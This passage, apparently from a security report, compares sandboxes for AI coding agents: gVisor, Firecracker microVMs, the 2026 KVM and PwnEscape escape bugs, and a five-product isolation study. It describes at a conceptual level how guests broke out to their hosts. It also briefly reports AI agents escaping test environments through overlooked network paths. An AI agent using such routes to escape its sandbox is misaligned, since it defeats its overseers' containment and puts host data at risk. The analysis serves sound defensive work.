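In the last case, gVisor ran a new process with root-like permissions until the process first created a child. Mondoo's *CVE-2025-2713* rates the bug's severity at 6.8 out of 10 and records no effect on other systems.

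The total is low partly because of how the project assigns CVE numbers. gVisor's *Security and Vulnerability Reporting* says that a bug generally qualifies only if it crosses the sandbox boundary, is specific to gVisor, and works for an attacker who does not control the sandbox's configuration. If an attacker takes over the Sentry but gets no further, the developers consider this "a notable bug" and by default give it no number. Researchers can request one, and at least two bugs in the table have published entries even though they stayed inside the sandbox.

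The record is therefore fair evidence that complete escapes rarely become public, but it is weak evidence of how often somebody breaks the Sentry. gVisor has three CVEs, and Andronchik and Lokhmakov count roughly 3,500 for the Linux kernel in the same period, but the comparison is not very useful because the kernel's developers assign CVE numbers far more freely.

### Slower calls and broken builds

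Every intercepted call requires a trip to the Sentry and back, and opening a shared file adds a trip to the Gofer if directfs is off. The added delay is small for programs that mostly calculate and much larger for those that make many small requests. `npm install`, which writes thousands of small files, is likely to be among the worst cases. gVisor's *Releasing Systrap* (2023) uses the database Redis in its tests as an example of a program limited mainly by the speed of system calls.

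The best recent compatibility figures come from the Chinese technology company Tencent, which uses gVisor to train models on programming tasks. In *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent*, Tan, Liu and Chen (2026) report running 74,379 test cases from ten collections, once in ordinary containers and once in gVisor. They then fixed many of the problems and ran the cases again. The table gives the pass rates for all ten collections combined and for four of them.

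| Collection | Cases | Ordinary container | gVisor before fixes | gVisor after fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 74,379 | 86.78% | 85.18% | 86.91% |
| SWE-smith | 38,513 | 99.37% | 97.42% | 99.31% |
| SWE-rebench | 21,336 | 83.33% | 83.33% | 83.77% |
| Multi-SWE-RL | 7,046 | 27.73% | 20.49% | 26.81% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 89 | 100% | 94.38% | 97.75% |

Tan and colleagues conclude that replacing ordinary containers with gVisor barely reduces correctness, which is true of the total across collections. gVisor cannot be better than Linux at running Linux programs, so its slight lead after the fixes must come from something else, such as tests that pass on some runs and fail on others. Such gains in some collections can hide real failures in others. On Multi-SWE-RL, gVisor still passed about 65 fewer cases than the ordinary container.

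The engineers also measured the improvement on the same cases they had fixed, so the earlier gap of 1.6 percentage points may be a better guide for a developer whose project is not in those collections. However, Tencent sends its fixes for gVisor bugs to the gVisor project, which should benefit other users. All three engineers work for a company that had already chosen gVisor, and they published the results on gVisor's blog.

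Some of the failures would be hard for a developer to diagnose. Gradle and CMake, two common build tools, sometimes run steps whose result depends on which finishes first. Slower system calls changed the timing, and builds that had worked by luck began to fail. gVisor also returned the wrong flags from the call that waits for activity on files. This made `tmux`, a program that keeps terminal sessions open, check repeatedly and use 96.6% of a processor core while doing nothing useful, compared with almost none in an ordinary container. On a laptop, a developer would mainly have noticed a noisy fan and short battery life.

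gVisor also lacks some of Linux's features. According to gVisor's *Applications*, io_uring is off by default, but most programs automatically use other calls instead. Programs in the sandbox can't use KVM, so a developer cannot run a hardware-accelerated virtual machine there, such as a phone emulator. They cannot mount a disk image formatted with ext4, Linux's usual file system, and most specialized hardware is unavailable apart from Nvidia's graphics processors and Google's AI chips. The project runs the test suites of Python, Java, Node.js, PHP and Go before each release, so ordinary programs in those languages should usually work.

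Running containers inside gVisor is easier than it used to be. Its developers aim to support enough of Linux's firewall rules for Docker to run there. Docker does not work in Claude Code's sandbox. In September 2026, gVisor's developers added support for systemd, the program that starts and manages services on most Linux systems.

### Common in data centres, awkward on a Mac

Cloud companies have a financial reason to choose gVisor. They often rent out virtual machines, and running a microVM inside one requires nested virtualization, which is slow. The alternative is a whole physical server, which is expensive. Lewis and Pratt (2020), in *Platform Portability*, present avoiding both as one of gVisor's main advantages, and Tan and colleagues give the same reason for Tencent's choice. Tencent also wanted to keep its existing container management tools and avoid maintaining many guest kernels.

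Several services for running agents' code now offer gVisor:

- Modal, which sells sandboxes for AI-generated code, runs them in gVisor or virtual machines.
- Ray, a system for spreading work across many computers, has an experimental library that runs agents' commands in gVisor.
- Kubernetes' *Agent Sandbox* supports it too, although users have to reach a program in the sandbox through a router because direct port forwarding does not work.

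Hosted services can also save an idle sandbox to disk and resume it later, even on a different machine. The developers report restoring a 2 GiB sandbox from disk in 939 milliseconds.

Little of this helps a developer with a laptop. A laptop is a physical machine, so its owner can run a microVM without paying extra or nesting one virtual machine inside another. gVisor also needs Linux. On a Mac, the developer has to run it inside a Linux virtual machine, where a hypervisor and a second kernel already separate the agent from macOS. gVisor would then mainly protect the guest's kernel. That is useful if the same virtual machine also holds another project's containers or credentials, but it adds a lot of complexity for one agent working in one folder.

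Linux users can run gVisor directly. As a demonstration, gVisor's developers ran OpenClaw and two other agent programs in separate sandboxes, and ran the language models locally in another sandbox (gVisor, 2026). They admit the arrangement makes no practical sense, but it shows that agent software works under gVisor.

gVisor needs administrator rights to set up a sandbox with network access, but it gives them up before running untrusted code. Its quick test command, `runsc do`, is a poor choice for an agent because by default it lets the sandbox read the host's entire file system, including the developer's SSH key. Developers who already use Docker can avoid this by installing gVisor as an additional runtime and selecting it with `--runtime=runsc`.

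## Firecracker and the 2026 escapes from Linux virtual machines

gVisor replaces the Linux kernel with a program that imitates it. Firecracker gives an agent's commands a real Linux kernel but runs that kernel in a microVM, so a command that takes over the kernel still has to get out of the virtual machine. Vercel (2026), a cloud company that sells sandboxes built on Firecracker, calls the microVM "the standard way" to run untrusted code. In the same year, researchers published four ways out of virtual machines on Linux hosts, and they demonstrated one of them against Firecracker.

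### How Firecracker confines a guest

The processor finds a program's data with page tables, which translate the addresses the program uses into places in physical memory. In a virtual machine, it translates each address twice, first with tables that the guest kernel controls and then with tables that KVM, in the host kernel, controls. An attacker who has taken over the guest kernel can write anything into the first set, but the second translation still leads only to memory that KVM has given the guest. The hardware enforces this on every access, provided that KVM has filled in its tables correctly.

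Firecracker is the virtual machine monitor in this arrangement. Agache, Brooker and colleagues at Amazon Web Services (AWS) described it in *Firecracker* (2020), a paper for the networked systems conference NSDI. QEMU, the monitor most people used with KVM, had more than 1.4 million lines of code, much of it for devices a server program never needs. Firecracker had about 50,000 lines of Rust, which, like gVisor's Go, prevents most memory errors. Firecracker emulated a disk, a network card, a serial port and a small part of a keyboard controller.

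According to the 2020 paper, a Firecracker guest could start running an application in under 125 milliseconds, and the monitor added less than 5 MB to the guest's own memory use. Amazon needed fast starts and low memory overhead because it starts very many short-lived machines. They matter less on a laptop, where the guest's kernel, compilers and tests will use far more memory than the monitor.

When `npm` saves a downloaded file in a Firecracker guest, the guest kernel handles the system call, chooses a place on its virtual disk and puts a request in a queue in guest memory. Firecracker reads the queue and writes the data into an ordinary host file that holds the disk's contents. The host kernel never receives the name of the file that `npm` saved. Agache and colleagues chose a virtual disk over sharing host folders because file-system code is large and complex, and a virtual disk keeps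 the guest from reaching most of that code on the host. This is inconvenient for coding agents because somebody has to copy the developer's project into the guest or use a different monitor that can share folders.

The download takes another route. Firecracker passes each outgoing packet to a TAP device, a virtual network connection in the host kernel, and the host's networking code processes the packet. Data the guest composed therefore reaches the host kernel, even though the guest cannot make a host system call.

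A separate program, the jailer, confines Firecracker. It puts Firecracker in its own namespaces, uses `chroot` to limit its view of the file system to one folder, drops its root privileges and applies a seccomp filter. In 2020 the filter allowed 24 system calls and 30 device commands. It could be that strict because Firecracker repeats the same few operations, unlike the commands an agent runs. An attacker who takes over Firecracker through a bug in an emulated device controls a process that can do very little, and needs a second bug to reach the rest of the host.

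The jailer does not confine KVM, which is part of the host kernel, or the networking code that handles the guest's packets. The 2020 paper puts KVM's size at 120,000 lines. The serious bugs in 2026 were in KVM and that networking code.

### Dirty Frag in a container and in a microVM

In May 2026, declaw.ai ran the public exploit for Dirty Frag's IPsec bug in a Docker container and in a Firecracker guest. The company sells agent sandboxes built on Firecracker, so it had an interest in the result.

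The exploit ran under an ordinary account in a container with a seccomp filter. It got root in less than two seconds because the filter allowed all the system calls it needed. declaw.ai could then read a password file, the host kernel's start-up options and the paths where Docker stores containers' files.

This list is less alarming than it looks, because any program in a default container can read the start-up options and the storage paths, and a container has its own password file. The exploit is dangerous because, like Copy Fail, it altered the page cache that the host and its other containers share.

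The container may also have been less strict than Docker's default. AWS's *"Dirty Frag" and other issues in Amazon Linux kernels* (2026) lists the ways an attacker can reach the IPsec bug, including the capability to administer the network and permission to create user namespaces. Docker's default settings withhold both. If the exploit's last step was to become root by launching `su`, the `no_new_privs` flag, which Docker leaves off, would probably have stopped it.

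declaw.ai deliberately made the Firecracker guest easier to attack. It had an unpatched kernel and no seccomp filter, and the test started as root with every capability. The exploit worked, but it corrupted only the guest kernel's page cache. From inside, the testers could not see the host's kernel or processes, they found only virtual disks, and every host network port they tried was closed. The exploit gained them almost nothing, because root in the guest can already change the guest's files.

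The test supports the argument that a kernel exploit damages the kernel it runs on, which in a virtual machine is the guest kernel. It provides little evidence of how well KVM or Firecracker resists attack, since Dirty Frag targets neither. Root in the guest may also be all an attacker wants, because it gives access to any token the developer has put there and to every file in a shared project folder.

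declaw.ai wrote that only one escape from KVM had ever been demonstrated publicly. That claim was out of date within weeks.

### Five bugs on the boundary

Five bugs disclosed between April and October 2026 could let a guest attack its host. Three were in KVM, one was in Firecracker and one was in the host's networking code.

| Bug | Component at fault | What the attacker needed | What researchers demonstrated | Who was affected | Fix |
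|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-5747 | Firecracker's virtual PCI devices | Root in the guest; more conditions to run code on the host | No public escape; the advisory warns of a crash and possible code execution | Firecracker 1.13.0 to 1.14.3, and 1.15.0 | Versions 1.14.4 and 1.15.1 |
| ITScape (CVE-2026-46316) | KVM's interrupt code for Arm processors | Root in a guest with at least two virtual processors | Host takeover on an emulated computer | Arm hosts whose kernels include code from April 2024 | 5 June |
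| Januscape (CVE-2026-53359) | KVM's shadow page tables | Root in the guest, and nested virtualization | Host crash in public; takeover with a withheld exploit | Intel and AMD hosts with kernels since 2010 | 19 June |
| Zapscape (CVE-2026-64561) | KVM's shadow page tables | Root in the guest, and nested virtualization | Host takeover on an emulated AMD computer | AMD hosts, and some Intel hosts, with kernels since July 2020 | 21 July |
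| PwnEscape (CVE-2026-99999) | The host kernel's IPv4 code | Crafted packets through a virtual network card; accounts differ on privileges | Memory leak on production hosts; host takeover in a laboratory | KVM hosts with that type of network card, on kernels since 2008 | 14 October |

INCIBE's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) describes a Firecracker bug that let a guest write outside the intended memory by changing a virtual device's settings after the device had started. Firecracker is written in Rust, which does not rule out every such error, at least in a program that exchanges data with a guest. Running code on the host required guest root and something more, such as a custom guest kernel or particular snapshot settings. An attacker who managed it would have controlled only the Firecracker process, which the jailer is meant to confine.

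The jailer also had a bug in January that could let an attacker overwrite files on the host, according to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-4532 · Amazon · Firecracker* (2026). But the attacker needed an account on the host and write access to the jailer's folders, so code in a guest could not exploit the bug by itself.

### Old code for virtual machines inside virtual machines

Hyunwoo Kim, who found Dirty Frag, also found all three KVM bugs. Two of them involve nested virtualization, where a guest runs virtual machines of its own. The processor can translate an address twice, but a nested guest needs a third translation. KVM therefore combines two sets of tables into one in software, using code for shadow page tables, which date from before processors could do the second translation.

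Januscape was a mistake in how KVM reuses these tables. The Hacker News (2026) explains that KVM looked for an existing table by its memory address without checking its type, so it sometimes reused the wrong one and its records became inconsistent. Usually the host kernel detected the damage and shut down, which also stopped every other virtual machine on the computer. Less often, KVM wrote to memory it had already released. Kim says he developed this into full control of the host, but he published only the crash.

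The rest of his account is credible. He submitted the exploit to kvmCTF, a programme Google started in 2024 to reward attacks on KVM. The programme pays up to $250,000 for a full escape, and Ars Technica's *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* (2026) reports that he received the full $250,000.

An administrator could block Januscape without a patch by turning off nested virtualization, as Red Hat's *CVE-2026-53359* recommends. Most guests never run the faulty code. In SC Media's *Linux bug dormant for 16 years can cause a VM escape*, the security director Jacob Krell says this is why hardly anyone had reviewed it in 16 years. A coding agent seldom needs a virtual machine inside its virtual machine, except perhaps to run a phone emulator, so a laptop sandbox can leave nested virtualization off with little loss of function.

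Zapscape came later and exploits the same part of KVM. Kim's *Zapscape* describes it as a separate bug with a different cause. His demonstration attacks Linux 7.1.3, the release that fixed Januscape on 4 July, so administrators who installed it were still exposed. Turning off nested virtualization protected against both bugs. On Intel processors, Zapscape also requires the host to offer the guest two particular table formats at once.

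ITScape, a flaw in the code that delivers interrupts to guests on Arm processors, was harder to avoid. It did not depend on nested virtualization, and VirtFusion's *ITScape (CVE-2026-46316)* says a new kernel was the only practical protection because Arm guests rely on that code. The exposure was much shorter, though, because the faulty code was only about two years old, and Debian 12 never included it.

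In the public demonstrations of ITScape and Zapscape, a program on an emulated host creates the guest that then attacks the host. To attack from a rented cloud machine, an attacker would still have to move the work into an existing guest and adapt the exploit to the host's kernel. Kim thinks neither step is difficult, and in *ITScape* he writes that a version ready for real use exists but will stay private.

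These bugs can also matter on computers that run no virtual machines. On Red Hat Enterprise Linux and some other distributions, any user can open `/dev/kvm`, the file through which programs use KVM. Kim says an ordinary program there could use Januscape or Zapscape to become root, and that Zapscape is easier to exploit this way. A developer who chooses a process sandbox over a virtual machine is still exposed to such bugs unless the sandbox hides that file.

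### PwnEscape and the packet that reached the host

From 18 August to 1 September 2026, Vercel offered researchers up to $1 million in total, with a limit of $50,000 per report, for breaking out of its sandbox. According to ITPro's *This company wants you to break out of its security sandbox*, Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, called the challenge a direct response to incidents in which AI agents had breached their test environments.

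Vercel runs each customer's code in a container inside a Firecracker microVM. It would not pay for an escape from the container to the guest, because it treats only the microVM as a security boundary and assumes that hostile code already controls the guest's kernel. It did pay for getting past its firewall, which runs on the host. Before the challenge, Vercel's chief technology officer had used an AI model without safeguards to attack the sandbox. The model mapped the guest kernel, built a virtual machine for testing and wrote a fuzzer, but did not escape.

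Paulos Yibelo of the security company pwn.ai found PwnEscape during the challenge. The bug involves checksums, which let a receiver detect damage to a packet. Calculating a checksum takes time, so a guest may leave it blank and attach instructions for where the host should write it. The host kernel checked a packet's header before following these instructions, so a hostile guest could point them at the header itself and make the kernel change a field it had already checked.

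The altered header specified a length greater than its actual size. The kernel used that length and copied about 32 bytes of neighbouring host memory into the outgoing packet, where the attacker could read them. Yibelo explains in iTnews that separate parts of the kernel relied on conflicting versions of one packet. In *Kritische Sicherheitslücke im Linux-Kernel*, Gerke dates the faulty code to Linux 2.6.27, released in 2008.

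KVM kept the guest in its own memory, and Firecracker passed the packet to the host's network connection, both as intended. The virtual machine had put nearly all of the host's system calls out of the attacker's reach, but it still passed data to the host kernel, and the code that received the data had a bug. Firecracker's small size gave no protection against this bug because it was in Linux.

A different network design might have prevented the escape. Some virtual machine monitors process the guest's packets in an ordinary program and open normal connections on the guest's behalf, so the host kernel never receives the guest's checksum instructions. An attacker could target that program instead, but taking it over would not by itself give them control of the kernel.

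### What the demonstrations covered

Clubic's *Alerte maximale dans le cloud* reports that Vercel confirmed a leak of host memory on its production servers, whereas pwn.ai took full control of a host only on its own laboratory machines. The tests also crashed a server and the virtual machines on it. The leak alone broke the security boundary, because host memory can contain another customer's secrets.

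In the laboratory, Yibelo ran Firecracker 1.16.1 as root without the jailer, which is not how Amazon intends it to be run in production. The exploit's last step made the Firecracker process run a function the attacker chose, and because that process ran as root, the attacker gained root privileges. iTnews notes that the jailer would have restricted what a compromised Firecracker process could do.

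The jailer would have made the published PwnEscape exploit fail as written, but a modified version might get past it. The exploit could already read and change the host's memory before it touched Firecracker, and the host kernel keeps the jailer's namespaces and filter in that memory. An attacker with enough control over what gets changed could remove those restrictions, or leave Firecracker alone and attack the kernel directly. The amount of extra work required depends on how freely the exploit can write. Cybernews' *Critical Linux kernel vulnerability leads to full KVM escape* quotes pwn.ai as having achieved "selected 64-byte host-kernel writes", which suggests real but limited control.

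AWS said that its EC2, Lambda and Fargate services were unaffected and that their customers needed to do nothing. The leak did work on Vercel's servers, which are whole physical machines that Vercel rents from EC2 to run its own virtual machines. AWS's assurance evidently does not cover a kernel that the customer maintains. A developer who runs Firecracker on a Linux laptop also maintains the host kernel, and has to update it and restart.

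Sources disagree about what privileges an attacker needs inside the guest. The Linux kernel's CVE team rated the bug 9.3 out of 10, and Cybernews says exploiting it requires no privileges, since most programs can send packets. Red Hat, Amazon and SUSE rated it 8.8, assuming the attacker needs some privileges. Clubic says the attacker needs high privileges. It seems more plausible that an attacker usually needs privileges, because the guest's kernel normally writes the checksum instructions, not ordinary programs. The difference matters little for an agent that already runs as root in its guest.

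On 14 October, the kernel's developers merged the fix, which makes the kernel drop a packet whose checksum would land in the header. Amazon Linux, Debian and Proxmox soon had new packages, but SUSE and Ubuntu were still working on theirs at the end of the month. The hosting company Hetzner used a temporary packet filter while it waited. Michael Tsirkin, the developer responsible for the fix, regards it as additional protection and plans a more thorough check of what guests send, according to Gerke.

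### Do the escapes refute the case for virtual machines?

The 2026 escapes refute the strongest claim for virtual machines, that code inside one cannot reach the host. Cybernews goes further and writes that KVM machines "were never truly isolated". By that standard almost no software isolates anything, because almost all of it has undiscovered bugs. A developer has to choose among imperfect boundaries, so it is more useful to compare how often each one fails and what an attacker needs to break it.

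Four escapes were published in about five months, far more than declaw.ai had reason to expect in May. But Red Hat counted four major privilege escalations in the ordinary kernel in about two weeks in the spring, and gVisor's developers list 25 high-impact kernel vulnerabilities so far for 2026. These lists use different criteria, so an exact ratio would be misleading, but usable exploits against the shared kernel appeared several times as often as virtual machine escapes.

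The escapes also clustered in KVM's shadow page table code. Solar Designer (2026), in *Re: KVM shadow EPT stale rmap use-after-free*, describes another bug there, reported by two Amazon engineers and made public in March. The Hacker News mentions one fixed in May. Counting Januscape and Zapscape, that makes at least three in 2026, and four if the March and May reports concern different bugs. This is a poor record, but turning off nested virtualization takes most of the shadow code out of a guest's reach, whereas the ordinary kernel's file and memory code can't be turned off.

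Few escapes were found before 2026, perhaps partly because few people looked for them. Krell expects AI tools to expose many more bugs this old in neglected code, and Kim also expects more KVM vulnerabilities. The discovery of PwnEscape supports their predictions. pwn.ai found it in three days with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, spending less than $700 on the model, not counting the time of the researchers, who directed the search and checked the results themselves. Adel Ka, a security engineer at Perplexity AI, says he rediscovered the bug in under two hours with an AI assistant, after seeing a screenshot of the reward notice and getting a one-word hint about the network interface. Yibelo replied that the search had become much easier once kernel developers were discussing the bug on public mailing lists.

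The same tools also find bugs in the ordinary kernel, so they won't necessarily erase the difference, but they make it risky to assume it will stay as large.

Attackers also need more to escape from a virtual machine. Copy Fail needed only an ordinary account and no race, while the KVM bugs required root in the guest. As Kim points out, code that starts without root first needs a bug like Dirty Frag, so the attacker needs two exploits. Januscape's public demonstration takes seconds to minutes to win its race, and a failed takeover may crash the host, which a laptop's owner would notice.

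The exploits also have to fit the host's kernel, and in declaw.ai's test the guest could not see which kernel the host was running. This is a serious obstacle for a malicious package that lands on thousands of different laptops, but an attacker with time to study one cloud provider's servers can overcome it more easily.

An agent that has root in its guest already meets the requirement for guest root. A developer can run the agent under an ordinary account instead, so that it would first have to gain root, but it may then be unable to install system packages.

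### What a reward measures

Google offers $250,000 for a full escape from KVM. That is about twice the most it offered for ordinary kernel exploits in kCTF (about $133,000), and about twelve times the $21,000 it offers for them in one version of the kernelCTF rules.

This fits the view that escapes are rarer and harder, but a reward also reflects how much damage the buyer fears. An escape threatens every customer on a cloud server, so Google might pay more for one even if it took no more work to find. Prices also vary with the buyer. Vercel paid Yibelo $50,000, the maximum under its rules, for a bug that affected many other companies. In Cybernews' *Massive zero-day*, one engineer claims, without offering evidence, that criminals would have paid $1 million. Vercel's chief technology officer suggested a shared fund for bugs that affect everybody.

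Somebody who could sell an escape for $50,000 or more has little reason to use it on a laptop to steal one developer's SSH key, unless that developer has access to something valuable. This reasoning is weaker once an exploit is public and free to copy. UW–Madison's *Cybersecurity Announcement* (2026) reported no known attacks using Januscape the day after its disclosure, and Cybernews reported none using PwnEscape. But laptops whose owners postpone restarts will stay vulnerable for much longer.

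An attacker may not need to escape the virtual machine. Vercel says that in recent incidents agents got out through a network path that the sandbox's designers had overlooked, without crossing a virtual machine's boundary. Vercel's firewall can add credentials to a request after it leaves the guest, so code in the guest never holds them and an injected command can't copy them, even with full control of the guest.

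### Which of these bugs matter on a Mac

Firecracker depends on KVM, so it does not run directly on macOS. Virtual machines on a Mac normally use Apple's hypervisor and a monitor written for it, so none of the five bugs lets code in such a guest take over macOS.

ITScape was a bug in Linux's KVM code for Arm processors. Recent Macs also have Arm processors, but macOS does not contain that code. PwnEscape was in Linux's network code. Apple's software also has to accept packets from a guest and could contain a similar mistake, but someone would have to find it separately.

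Most agent sandboxes on a Mac run a Linux guest, so Linux bugs still matter there. Dirty Frag can give an attacker root in the guest. If the guest runs its own virtual machines with KVM, a KVM escape could compromise the guest but not the Mac.

Calif demonstrated an escape that is more relevant to Mac users. It attacks QEMU, which the Mac application UTM can use to run virtual machines. The attacker needs root in the guest, QEMU's remote-display server must be on, and the user must have chosen UTM's emulation mode. UTM leaves the display server off by default and normally uses Apple's Virtualization framework, which bypasses QEMU. The exploit can therefore work on one UTM virtual machine but not another, depending on a setting that many users would choose for compatibility or speed.

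Apple's hypervisor is not on the 2026 list, but this is weak evidence that it is stronger than KVM. Google's kvmCTF pays only for attacks on KVM, Vercel's challenge ran on Linux servers, and anyone can read KVM's source code.

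## Five agent sandboxes measured on one machine

Vulnerability counts are an uneven way to compare sandboxes because they depend on where people look for bugs. In May 2026, Andronchik and Lokhmakov instead installed five sandbox products on one physical server running Ubuntu 24.04, kept each product's default settings, and made the same six measurements of each.

Three of the products run code in microVMs: arrakis uses the Cloud Hypervisor monitor, E2B uses Firecracker, and microsandbox uses libkrun. The other two are Daytona, which runs code in Docker containers, and gVisor. For half of the measurements, the researchers ran test programs inside the sandboxes and inspected the products' processes on the host. For the other half, which cover past vulnerabilities, patch delays and fuzzing, they searched public records and source code. They did not rank the products overall.

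### Host calls, filters and leaks

| Product | Engine | Distinct host calls, light / heavy load | Calls the engine's filter allows | Exploit-related functions reachable, of 14 | Kernel that answers them | Host details leaked, of 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| arrakis | Cloud Hypervisor | 5 / 8 | 32 of 33 threads filtered | 12 | Guest's | 1 |
| E2B | Firecracker | 13 / 13 | 55 | 7 | Guest's | 0 |
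| microsandbox | libkrun | 22 / 25 | No filter | 11 | Guest's | 0 |
| gVisor | gVisor | 33 / 41 | 84 | 5 | gVisor's own | 2 |
| Daytona | runc | 57 / 62 | No filter | 11 | Host's | 10 |

The host-call counts for E2B, microsandbox and gVisor come from a blog summary of the study, *AI Code Sandbox Security Showdown* (2026). The summary has errors elsewhere, such as the wrong fuzzing service for gVisor, so these six numbers are a little less reliable than the rest.

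The researchers counted host calls with strace, a tool that records the system calls a process makes. In Daytona, the sandboxed program makes the calls itself. In the other four products, the monitor or gVisor's Sentry makes them while serving the program. The researchers measured ordinary work, not an attack. A hostile program in Daytona could have tried hundreds of other calls because no filter blocked them, whereas a program in a microVM can add only the calls it can get the monitor to make.

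Even so, arrakis's five calls understate how much of the host kernel it exposes. A monitor makes all its requests to KVM through one call, `ioctl`, so all of KVM, including the code behind Januscape and Zapscape, adds only one to the count. Cloud Hypervisor also uses io_uring for its virtual disks by default, and strace does not list each request in an io_uring queue. A bug like PwnEscape would not show up in the count either, because sending a packet is part of normal work.

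The number of system calls a filter allows matters once an attacker has taken over the engine. E2B's filter allowed 55, the fewest in the study but more than twice the 24 that Amazon reported for Firecracker in 2020. On arrakis, the monitor's main thread had no filter. Threads in one process share memory, so an attacker who controls a filtered thread may be able to interfere with the unfiltered one.

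The researchers ran small programs that tried to use each of the 14 exploit-related functions, which include the key store, the profiler and certain device files. microsandbox and Daytona both scored 11, but this column is misleading by itself because Daytona's 11 are in the host's kernel, while microsandbox's are normally in the guest's.

For the same reason, gVisor's 5 and E2B's 7 do not show which protects the host better. gVisor scored lower because its developers have left out or disabled features that E2B's Linux guest includes. The researchers nevertheless cite the 5 as evidence that gVisor resists escapes. They also write that arrakis would have scored 14 if they had checked only the monitor's main thread for a filter. This is hard to explain, because a filter on the monitor does not apply to calls that the guest's kernel handles.

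The last column compares 28 facts about the machine as read inside each sandbox and on the host. Daytona revealed facts including the kernel version, the processor's model and microcode revision, the amount of memory and the disks' serial numbers. The kernel version is the most useful to an attacker, who can use it to pick an exploit that works on that version. arrakis revealed only the processor's name, which a setting can hide. Daytona's total is slightly unstable because an earlier run gave a different result for the list of disk partitions.

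### Defaults that outweigh the engine

A test program in an arrakis guest could open KVM's device file, `/dev/kvm`. Three read-only queries showed that KVM was working inside the guest and could run another virtual machine with up to six virtual processors, though the researchers did not create one. The default arrakis image has nested virtualization turned on and runs code as root.

Nested virtualization is an important exception to the rule that functions in a microVM lead only to the guest's kernel, because the host's KVM does much of the work of running a nested machine. Januscape and Zapscape both required root in the guest and nested virtualization. Kim disclosed them after the study, so the researchers could not have tested for them, but an arrakis guest on an unpatched host would probably have met both conditions as soon as it started. E2B's guests run the same kind of hardware-separated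 kernel but don't offer this route, if E2B's default image is as restrictive as its score suggests.

Daytona's main problem is its use of Docker's privileged mode, which was also its developers' choice. That mode turns off the seccomp filter and AppArmor and rules out user namespaces and the `no_new_privs` flag. Users cannot restore any of these without changing Daytona's code. They also cannot limit the number of processes in a container, because Daytona has no setting for it. runc itself supports all five protections.

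Some of the measurements are hard to reconcile with privileged mode. Docker normally gives a privileged container every capability and access to the host's devices, but the first process in Daytona's container had no capabilities, and device rules blocked three of the 14 functions. The researchers suggest that Daytona's privileged setting restores the capabilities when the user's program starts, but that does not obviously explain the device rules. This may now be difficult to check because, according to Prasakis, Daytona moved its code to private repositories in June 2026. He lists Daytona as offering both containers and microVMs, so a current user may get a different boundary from the one in the study.

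The researchers also counted how many of seven standard Linux protections each product applied to its engine:

- gVisor applied four.
- E2B applied two.
- arrakis and Daytona applied one each.
- microsandbox applied none.

They warn against comparing these totals across engines, because gVisor is partly built from such protections, while a microVM uses them as a second barrier behind the hypervisor. That second barrier is still worth having. microsandbox's monitor ran as root with every capability and no filter, so an attacker who took it over would have controlled the host. However, the test software also ran as root, so a developer who starts microsandbox from an ordinary account may get a less privileged monitor.

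### Engines more than a year old

Operating system updates fix a developer's kernel, but often not the monitor in a sandbox product. arrakis and E2B each specify one version of their monitor, so their users get a fix only when the product's developers choose a newer version. A user can therefore install every system update and still run a monitor with a published vulnerability.

arrakis adopted Cloud Hypervisor 44.0 on 4 February 2025 and was still using it 471 days later, after 12 further releases. The researchers identify two fixes that it had missed:

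- CVE-2026-27211 let a guest obtain information from the host by misusing a disk-image format in which one file can refer to another. Cloud Hypervisor's developers fixed it on 20 February 2026, about three months before the study.
- CVE-2026-45782 was a memory error in the virtual disk, present in the default configuration. According to the advisory, a hostile guest could use it to run code on the host. The fix was only a week old when the researchers checked.

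E2B publishes a version of its software that customers can run on their own servers. By the researchers' count, that version had specified the same build of Firecracker 1.14.1 for 399 days. The build lacked the fix for CVE-2026-5747, the bug in Firecracker's virtual PCI devices, although the fix had been available for at least 44 days. E2B had released a newer build in May to address a different problem, with saving and restoring machines. The version E2B runs in its own cloud is not public.

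Daytona, which had the weakest isolation, had the newest engine. Its installation instructions use Docker's own packages, which included fixes for all four runc escapes in the study's two-year period. The researchers first concluded the opposite because they had assumed that Daytona used Ubuntu's copy of runc. gVisor users who follow its regular releases were also up to date, having received fixes for its four most recent CVEs 165 to 458 days before the CVEs were published.

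The delay between a bug's publication and the release of a fix by the engine's developers was almost always zero, because they usually keep a bug secret until the fix is ready and then publish both on the same day. The delay is therefore a poor measure of how fast they work.

An old engine is not necessarily vulnerable. CVE-2026-5747 affected Firecracker only from version 1.13.0, so earlier versions were safe from it. The researchers inferred exposure from version numbers and did not attempt any attacks. At the time, nobody had published a complete escape for either the Firecracker bug or the one in Cloud Hypervisor's virtual disk, whereas complete exploits for the ordinary kernel were already public. An outdated microVM could therefore have been harder to escape than a container on an unpatched kernel. The risk grows the longer the old version stays in use, because someone may publish an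 exploit that any attacker could then use.

### Few reported bugs, or few people looking

The researchers found 11 CVEs in the five engines over the 24 months to 20 May 2026. runc had four, all escapes, though one was limited. Three of the four, from November 2025, involved the same kind of mistake in setting up a container's file systems that caused runc bugs in 2019 and 2023. gVisor had three, none of them escapes, and Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor had two each.

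libkrun had none, and the researchers sensibly refuse to count this in its favour. They found no public fuzzing of libkrun and no academic study of its security, so the clean record may only mean that nobody has searched. They call the risk of undiscovered bugs in microsandbox unmeasured.

The engines differ widely in how much public fuzzing they get. gVisor's developers fuzz it continuously and publish the results. Cloud Hypervisor's code includes fuzz tests for 18 components, but the project's automatic checks only confirm that the tests compile. One of those components is the virtual disk, where a member of the Qubes OS security team found CVE-2026-45782 by hand. Firecracker's public code contains no fuzzer, though Amazon probably runs one privately. Continuous fuzzing is a sign of effort, but it doesn't prove that software has few bugs. The Linux kernel is also fuzzed continuously, yet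 the Copy Fail bug remained in it for about nine years.

Firecracker had the smallest filter but also two CVEs that the researchers class as escapes. One bug was in Firecracker's virtual devices and the other in its jailer. Both are ordinary programs, so the researchers are wrong to place the bugs in kernel code that the filter allows. Counting host calls does not help predict such bugs because the count leaves out the engine's own code.

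Using all six measurements, the researchers judged each product on four questions. The answers were "qualifies", "qualifies with caveats" or "does not qualify".

| Product | Resists escape | Hides the host's details | Lets users add protections | Delivers fixes promptly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arrakis | With caveats | With caveats | Yes | No |
| E2B, self-hosted | With caveats | Yes | Yes | No |
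| microsandbox | With caveats | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| gVisor | Yes | With caveats | With caveats | Yes |
| Daytona | No | No | No | Yes |

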